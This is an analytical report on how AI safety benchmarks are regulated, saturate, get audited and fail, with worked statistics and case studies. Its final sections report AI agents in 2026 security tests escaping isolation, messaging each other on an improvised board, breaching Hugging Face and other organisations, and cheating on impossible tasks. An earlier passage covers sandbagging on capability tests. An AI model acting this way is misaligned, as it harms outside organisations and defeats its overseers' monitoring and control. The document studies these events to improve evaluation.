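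### Benchmarks in European law

Writing an assumption into law may entrench it most deeply, because changing a law takes a formal procedure. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers to benchmarks in several places.

| Provision | Role of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Article 15(2), on high-risk systems such as those used in hiring | The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and other ways to measure accuracy and robustness |
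| Article 51(1), on general-purpose models | Benchmarks are among the tools for judging whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which would classify it as posing systemic risk |
| Annex XIII | Benchmark results are one of seven criteria the Commission considers when it classifies a model itself, along with computing power, number of users and others |

The Act has entrenched the practice of using benchmarks, but regulators remain free to choose and replace the tests because none of these provisions names a particular benchmark. Article 51 also lets the Commission update the benchmarks and indicators without a new law.

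The Act is much more specific about computing power. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it. The amount of computing power is easier to verify than a benchmark score, but it is only a rough proxy for capabilities, because better training methods can produce the same capabilities with less. The Commission can also amend this threshold, but until it does, developers and regulators will base their plans on it.

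Developers' incentives add to Salaudeen and colleagues' worry that the benchmarks behind Article 51 may miss the risk. A high capability score can bring extra legal duties under Article 51, so a developer may benefit from a low score, whereas on HarmBench it benefits from a high one. Eriksson and colleagues discuss "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming on a test. They cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while performing normally on harmless ones. The experiment shows that sandbagging is possible, but it doesn't show that any developer has done it to avoid regulation.

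Articles 15 and 51 don't set out what makes a benchmark valid. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Eriksson and colleagues could consider only its first two drafts, which mention benchmarks as a way to assess risk. The final version, from July 2025, asks signatories whose models pose systemic risk to ensure that their evaluations have three properties:

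- Internal validity: the result is correct for the test setting and doesn't come from a flaw in the method.
- External validity: the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- Reproducibility: other people can obtain the same result.

External validity covers much of the extrapolation link, usually the weakest step in the argument from a score to a hazard. The final Code also lists benchmarks as only one of several methods, which include adversarial testing and studies of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. In principle, this is a sensible defence against relying on one entrenched test.

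It will be harder to apply. No AI safety benchmark appears to have passed a check against harm in real use, so a strict reading of external validity would exclude most of them, and a loose one would change little. Reproducibility should be easier to enforce, but many benchmarks still fall short. In one analysis that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only four of 24 language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results.

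### Stable measure or closed circle

The strongest argument for keeping a benchmark fixed is that stability makes errors detectable. De Vries could detect changes in atmospheric carbon-14 because radiocarbon laboratories measured samples consistently. Stewart and colleagues could show that HarmBench measures more than one attribute because HELM had given 81 models the same items and used the same judges for all of them. If HELM had changed its judges every few months, nobody could have told whether an odd pattern came from the models or the grading.

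Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that a fixed benchmark can gradually change what people mean by the capability it measures. Developers build systems that do well on the benchmark, and researchers then define the capability as success on it. The systems and the definition come to fit each other, so the benchmark seems more and more accurate.

Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from the usual version of Goodhart's law, in which the target stays the same but the measure stops tracking it. For example, a school might raise its test scores without teaching children to read any better, and parents could discover this by asking a child to read a book. In the case Kalaitzidis describes, people come to believe that reading is whatever the test measures, so nobody thinks to check the scores that way.

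He proposes stating the claimed capability before choosing a test, working out what a system would need to have it, and then asking whether a system without it could still pass. HarmBench's copyright items fail this check as a test of refusal.

Kalaitzidis's example shows how an assumption can persist in work that tries to abandon it. Dupoux and colleagues criticise the way current AI systems learn and propose systems that learn on their own from experience. Kalaitzidis argues that a system that works in the old way would still do well on their proposed tests. A safety researcher could easily make the same mistake, for example by replacing HarmBench with harder and more realistic requests while still counting every refusal as safe.

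Kalaitzidis's argument is conceptual and concerns capability benchmarks, so it provides no direct evidence that safety benchmarks have the same problem. Kalaitzidis also goes too far in suggesting that a field can't see the limits of its own evaluations. Eriksson and colleagues found about 110 publications that point out such limits, many of them by AI researchers. However, researchers apparently find it easier to see a benchmark's faults than to stop using it. A 2021 survey that Eriksson and colleagues mention had already found "surprisingly consistent critique" across many areas of machine learning.

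Harm is also harder to redefine than intelligence or reasoning. A bank that loses money to fraud will record the loss whatever HarmBench's developers count as harmful. Safety researchers can avoid judging a benchmark by its own definition of harm, but only if they check it against such records.

One way to tell whether people have come to define a hazard by what a benchmark measures is to ask the benchmark's users to describe a harm that would not change the score. An easy example for HarmBench is a chatbot that wrongly reassures someone with chest pain. Most safety researchers could probably give a similar example, but someone who knows the benchmark only from a company ranking may find it harder.

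## Deciding when to re-examine a benchmark, and what to do with it

Critics have described the faults of AI benchmarks for years, but most people have kept using the benchmarks. Developers could remedy this by publishing in advance the conditions that would make them re-examine a benchmark. Outsiders should be able to observe whether those conditions are met, so that the decision doesn't depend on whether a company likes its latest score.

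| Ground | What someone would observe | Warrant it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Nearly all current models pass nearly all items | Decision: the score separates the models that people have to choose between |
| Leaked items | Models reproduce items or answers from memory, or do much better on public items than on private ones | Generalisation: the items are independent of the model |
| Faulty scoring | Experts who reread a sample of replies overturn many of the grades | Scoring: the grades match those of competent people |
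| A new kind of system or use | Models get tools, longer tasks or different users | Extrapolation: the test resembles real use |
| Disagreement with a better measure | A more realistic test, or a count from real use, ranks the models differently | Extrapolation, or scoring if both measures grade the same replies |
| An unexpected incident | Harm occurs that would be very unlikely if the claim based on the score were true | Extrapolation, and any decision that relied on it |

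Whether an incident is unexpected depends on how many times the system has been run. Suppose a developer claims, based on a good test score, that an agent does something seriously harmful in at most one run in 10,000. If the claim is true, the chance of any such action in 1,000 runs is at most about 10%, so an incident would be a good reason to check the test. In a million runs, up to 100 incidents would be consistent with the claim. Developers therefore need to record the number of runs as well as the incidents.

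The claim also has to cover the kind of harm that occurred. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its HarmBench score may still be accurate, but anyone who expected the score to rule out such advice was using it too broadly.

### How saturation removes information

Item response theory gives a way to calculate what a test loses as it becomes too easy. In the two-parameter model, the information that item $j$ provides about a model's ability $\theta$ is

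$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2 \, P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P_j(\theta)\bigr)$$

where $a_j$ is the item's discrimination and $P_j(\theta)$ is the model's chance of passing. The product $P(1-P)$ is largest when $P$ is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At a pass rate of 0.93 it is $0.93 \times 0.07 \approx 0.065$, about a quarter of the maximum.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. For items with a discrimination of 1:

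| Chance of passing each item | Information per item | Share of the maximum | Standard error with 100 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 100% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 64% | 0.25 | 156 |
| 0.93 | 0.065 | 26% | 0.39 | 384 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4% | 1.01 | 2,525 |

The three saturated datasets in HELM Safety have mean pass rates of about 0.93, so they would need nearly four times as many items to be as precise as a well-targeted test. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every item has the same pass rate. If half of the items had a pass rate of 0.86 and everyone passed the other half, the mean would still be 0.93, but the average information per item would fall from 0.065 to 0.060.

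A saturated test can still be useful. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. A saturated refusal test can also reveal that something has gone wrong with a new model, for example if the model passes only 70% of SimpleSafetyTests.

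Saturation is a more urgent problem in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a test that every new model passes can't show that a model lacks an ability.

The host of Epoch AI's podcast says most benchmarks now last only months, and very good ones a year or two. Burnham gives GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from the end of 2023, as an example of a durable benchmark. He thinks models saturated it about two years later. Several experts checked each question, which made the benchmark expensive.

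### Revising too early and too late

A needless revision breaks the comparison with older scores, takes staff time and may introduce new faults. But if a revision comes too late, people will have made release decisions using a score that no longer means what they think.

Whether it is worse to keep a misleading benchmark or to change a sound one depends on what people use the score for, as in other cases of inductive risk. A year of misleading scores could matter far more than a break in the series if the test triggers safeguards against biological weapons. The opposite may be true if the test only helps shoppers compare chatbots.

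Checking a benchmark takes much less work than revising it, so it should take much less evidence to justify a check. If 10% of the items are faulty, a random sample of 30 has a $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$ chance of including at least one faulty item. Checking the sample might take an afternoon if the faults are obvious, but specialists need much longer to find subtle ones. Checking at fixed points, such as every major model release, would stop a developer from checking only the tests on which its models do badly.

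Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, suggests improving them continually, as programmers do with open-source software, instead of working for months in private on a polished paper. Burnham suggests first releasing a few items near the hard end of the planned range to see whether models can already do them. Both practices would catch some faults earlier. But if a benchmark changes every month, its developers will have to number the versions and measure how scores on each version relate to scores on the previous one so that people can follow trends.

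### Five possible decisions

After a check, a benchmark's developers can do one of five things.

| Decision | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | The check finds nothing that affects the claim | Using SimpleSafetyTests as an alarm for models that comply with plainly dangerous requests |
| Narrow the claim | The score is sound but supports less than people take from it | Describing HELM's HarmBench score as a measure of how models answer single, undisguised requests |
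| Repair items | The faults are in items that someone can identify | Leaving copyright items out of a refusal score |
| Replace and link | The attribute still matters, but the items are too easy, leaked or faulty | Writing harder, private requests and running some models on both sets |
| Retire it | The score misleads people and repairs would cost more than a new test | Ceasing to report it, while keeping the old data available |

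Narrowing the claim is the easiest change because nobody has to build anything. However, it only works if the people who quote the score also adopt the narrower claim, since someone who reads only a company ranking won't see the careful wording on the benchmark's own page.

Developers can repair a benchmark's items and keep old scores usable if they have stored each model's result on every item, because they can then recalculate the scores without the faulty items. They should decide what counts as a faulty item before they see which models would gain from its removal. Otherwise they may look harder for faults in the items that their favourite model failed.

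### Linking an old version to a new one

When developers replace a test, they can keep old and new scores comparable by running some models on both versions. Suppose that a refusal test of 400 items has become too easy, and its developers write 400 harder ones. Four models take both tests, with these invented results:

| Model | Old test | New test | Log-odds, old | Log-odds, new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
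| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.71 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.81 | 2.94 | 1.45 | 1.49 |
| D | 0.93 | 0.45 | 2.59 | −0.20 | 2.79 |

The log-odds of a score $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the Rasch model holds and the items within each test are equally hard, a model's log-odds on a test equal its ability minus the test's difficulty. The gap between a model's log-odds on two tests is then the difference in difficulty between the tests, which should be the same for every model apart from chance.

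Models A, B and C have similar gaps, with an average of 1.39. Model D's gap is twice that average. The standard error of one model's gap is about 0.2, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. D may have been trained on the old items, or the new test may contain a kind of request that D handles badly. The developers should leave D out of the link, report that they did, and find out why it differs.

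They can now translate scores. Suppose model E scores 0.90 on the new test and has never taken the old one. Its equivalent on the old test is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.20 + 1.39)}} \approx 0.97$$

Before its developer withdrew it, Model F scored 0.70 on the old test, which translates to about 0.37 on the new one. Someone who compared the raw scores of 0.70 and 0.90 would badly underestimate the difference between F and E.

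With only three models in the link, the average gap has a standard error of about 0.12. E's equivalent score on the old test could therefore be anywhere from about 0.966 to 0.979, before allowing for chance variation in E's own score.

Real items differ in difficulty, so researchers would normally fit an item response model to all the individual responses instead of using this shortcut. They have to assume that both tests measure the same attribute, so for HarmBench they would probably need separate links for direct, contextual and copyright requests. The linking models should come from several developers and cover a wide range of scores, and someone has to run them before their developers withdraw them.

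Converting new benchmark scores to the old scale makes the two sets comparable, but it won't make them valid if the old scores never tracked harm.

### Getting new evidence from old replies

Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can study only the replies someone saved. Archaeologists are in a similar position because digging up a site usually destroys it. *How Archaeological Evidence Bites Back* (Wylie, 2017) describes three strategies they use to get new evidence from old material.

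#### Secondary retrieval

Secondary retrieval means using new tools to extract data that the original researchers couldn't get. In the 1970s, researchers used grave goods and other signs to identify immigrants in a late Roman cemetery at Lankhills, in Winchester. A later team analysed the chemistry of the teeth, which indicates where people grew up. Only half of the people with local chemistry had local-style burials, and so did several people who had probably grown up far outside Britain. The earlier researchers had traced most of the immigrants to central Europe, but burial and chemistry both indicated that origin in only one case.

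For a benchmark, the equivalent is to regrade stored replies with a better judge, which is possible only if someone kept the full text. An archive of only passes and failures is enough to study patterns across items, but not to check whether a pass was a mistake.

Secondary retrieval can also show that researchers were asking the wrong question. For example, attempts to trace Bronze Age copper objects to their mines gave messy results. Mark Pollard and Peter Bray argued that people had repeatedly melted and mixed the metal, so the messy results were evidence of how they reused it. Similarly, if graders keep disagreeing about certain replies, the disagreement may be evidence that models often give partial help.

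#### Recontextualisation

Recontextualisation means comparing pieces of existing data with one another or with new finds. The archaeologist Anna Boozer excavated a house in Roman Egypt that didn't fit the standard classification of houses there. She found that the classification came from a single site, Karanis, excavated in the 1920s and 1930s, whose site report covered only the largest houses. Houses on neighbouring sites varied much more. Boozer still met stiff resistance, and critics of the classification had to show that their unusual houses weren't just badly preserved.

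The HarmBench audit similarly reused old data. HELM had graded each item to rank models, and Stewart and colleagues used the same grades to test whether the items belonged together.

Wylie also describes archaeologists who discard doubtful radiocarbon samples, build several possible chronologies, and check which assumptions affect the dates most. A benchmark team could similarly remove items that may have leaked, try several weightings, and report which of these choices change how the models rank.

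#### Experimental simulation

Researchers can also build a model from old data and change its conditions. In 1986, Kent Flannery and Robert Reynolds used archaeological finds and ancient climate data to simulate how a small group of foragers in Mexico's Oaxaca valley might have taken up farming. When they switched off the simulated foragers' ability to learn from experience, the group's performance peaked early and then swung up and down, unlike anything in the archaeological record. This gave some support to the idea that learning had mattered.

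Testers could use archived responses to simulate how a ranking would change if one developer had trained on a third of the items. OpenAI's simulated release of GPT-5.4 also reused past conversations, giving them to a new model. Such results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are better for finding weak points in a benchmark than for proving that it works.

All three strategies need records of the exact prompts, the replies, the versions of the harness and the judge, and the dates. Some replies to dangerous requests would be unsafe to publish, so an archive may have to restrict access to them.

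Wylie, in *Legacy Data, Radiocarbon Dating and Robustness Reasoning*, also warns that agreement between lines of evidence can be spurious. Even if new judges agree closely about stored replies, they can't detect a danger that the original prompts never tested.

### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned

The best-documented cases of a developer auditing and then abandoning a benchmark involve capability tests. In SWE-bench, a model has to change the code of a real software project to fix a reported problem, and the change is graded by running the project's own tests. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

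By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026, it audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

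| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public part |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 731 |
| Problems that engineers reviewed | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently | 286 that an automated filter had flagged |
| Engineers per problem | At least six | Five |
| Faulty problems | At least 59.4% of the 138 | 249 according to the engineers, 200 according to a review by AI agents and a researcher |
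| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27% to 34% |

The most common fault in SWE-bench Verified was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail. Another 18.8% of the audited problems had tests for features that the description didn't ask for.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. That is about 82 problems. If all of these were impossible, the highest fair score would be about 84%, so the best models were already close to the limit. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, and its audit was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong answers because it focused on problems o3 often failed.

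OpenAI also found that the problems had leaked. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which makes sense if it had seen the answers. The leak therefore made scores too high while the other fault made them too low, and nobody could tell from the total how much each contributed.

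The SWE-bench Pro results seem to have the same mixture of faults. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 of the 731 problems are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those passes may have been deserved, but others probably came from weak tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all problems.

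OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral auditor. But it published the numbers and several examples, and the second audit embarrassed the company by showing that its recommendation had been a mistake.

OpenAI stopped recommending the replacement after about five months. Both benchmarks took their problems and tests from the history of real software projects, where programmers write a test to check one particular change. OpenAI now thinks such tests are often too strict for grading other solutions. Replacing a benchmark does little good if the new one relies on the same faulty assumption.

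The audits also matter for safety because OpenAI uses capability results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. It acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. If a faulty test makes a model seem less capable than it is, the safeguards may come too late.

### Why safety tests get fewer audits

No one appears to have withdrawn a widely used refusal benchmark after publishing a similar audit. HELM closed its leaderboards without claiming that the scores had become invalid. The closest cases are revisions to tests of dangerous capabilities, such as *LABBench2* and the harder cyber ranges that the UK AI Security Institute is building.

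One reason may be that a false pass on a refusal test makes a model look better, so its developer has little reason to search for one. By contrast, OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified after its models seemed to be stuck, and correcting a false failure there makes a model look better. If a judge wrongly passed 3 of every 100 replies on a refusal test, it would miss a third of the unsafe replies from a model that scored 0.94. Anyone who audits a safety test should therefore read a random sample of the passes as well as the failures.

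### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

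METR investigated independently and estimated that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack (Exame, *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA*, 2026). METR cautioned that the logs were enormous and incomplete, and that it had used AI agents to help read them.

Later that month, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026). In August, CNA reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations (*OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*, 2026).

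#### What earlier evaluations had shown

Capability tests had given some warning, since Claude Mythos Preview had already completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack. But the testers had told it to attack, so the result couldn't show whether a model would attack a system outside its task.

Refusal tests were even less relevant. No user asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so even a perfect HarmBench score would not have helped predict whether the incident would happen. OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such tests only after the incident.

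OpenAI did have more direct warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting unauthorised internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on others. So the incident showed that OpenAI had no test for this behaviour and no reliable way to act on what its staff had seen, more than it contradicted a good safety score.

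The benchmark was also at fault. The models were taking ExploitGym, in which they must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Impossible tasks only lower the score on most benchmarks, but here they gave very persistent agents a reason to look for answers elsewhere.

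The scoring rule may have made this worse. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), summarising a Fortune article, describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two colleagues. An agent got the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, which Knox thinks was probably one cause of the behaviour. OpenAI also says its version of the grader didn't check whether an agent had found the answer in the intended way, so a high score could have come from cheating.

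Several of the grounds for re-examination therefore applied to ExploitGym before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed. Someone could easily have listed the tasks that no model had ever solved, and an expert could have checked whether those tasks were possible.

#### What OpenAI changed

At first, OpenAI treated the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had turned to forbidden strategies because their tasks were hard, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. A security flaw needs a patch, but if models tend to cheat on hard tasks, every test with hard tasks may need re-examining.

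OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and limited their internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also training models with graders that reward reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

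In OpenAI's new evaluation, models were in some cases at least 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. This is encouraging for ChatGPT users, but it may not carry over to a different harness, such as one used in a company's internal tests.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. To investigate the incident, it ran improved monitors over stored records of the models' reasoning and actions, a good example of secondary retrieval. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve those monitors, so their success on the same records is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

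#### Since the autumn of 2026

More incidents came to light in September. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were and how many runs they came from.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions, though apparently without exposing private information. Hours later, it announced that it had paused training of its latest models, its second such pause in three months. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

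Training resumed on 1 October, although OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that gained limited internet access in September through a configuration error. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their test environments. They succeeded in some cases, and the company fixed the flaws they found. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that was trivial to exploit while hiding from its monitors.

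On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

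California is one of a dozen states suing OpenAI, and its complaint of 17 November cites the Hugging Face attack, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested highly capable models without proper oversight. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations yet.

OpenAI's condition for resuming training was its own confidence, which outsiders can't observe. It could have set a condition outsiders could check, such as METR and Redwood confirming the fixes, or the models staying within their limits in a stated number of runs on unsolvable tasks.
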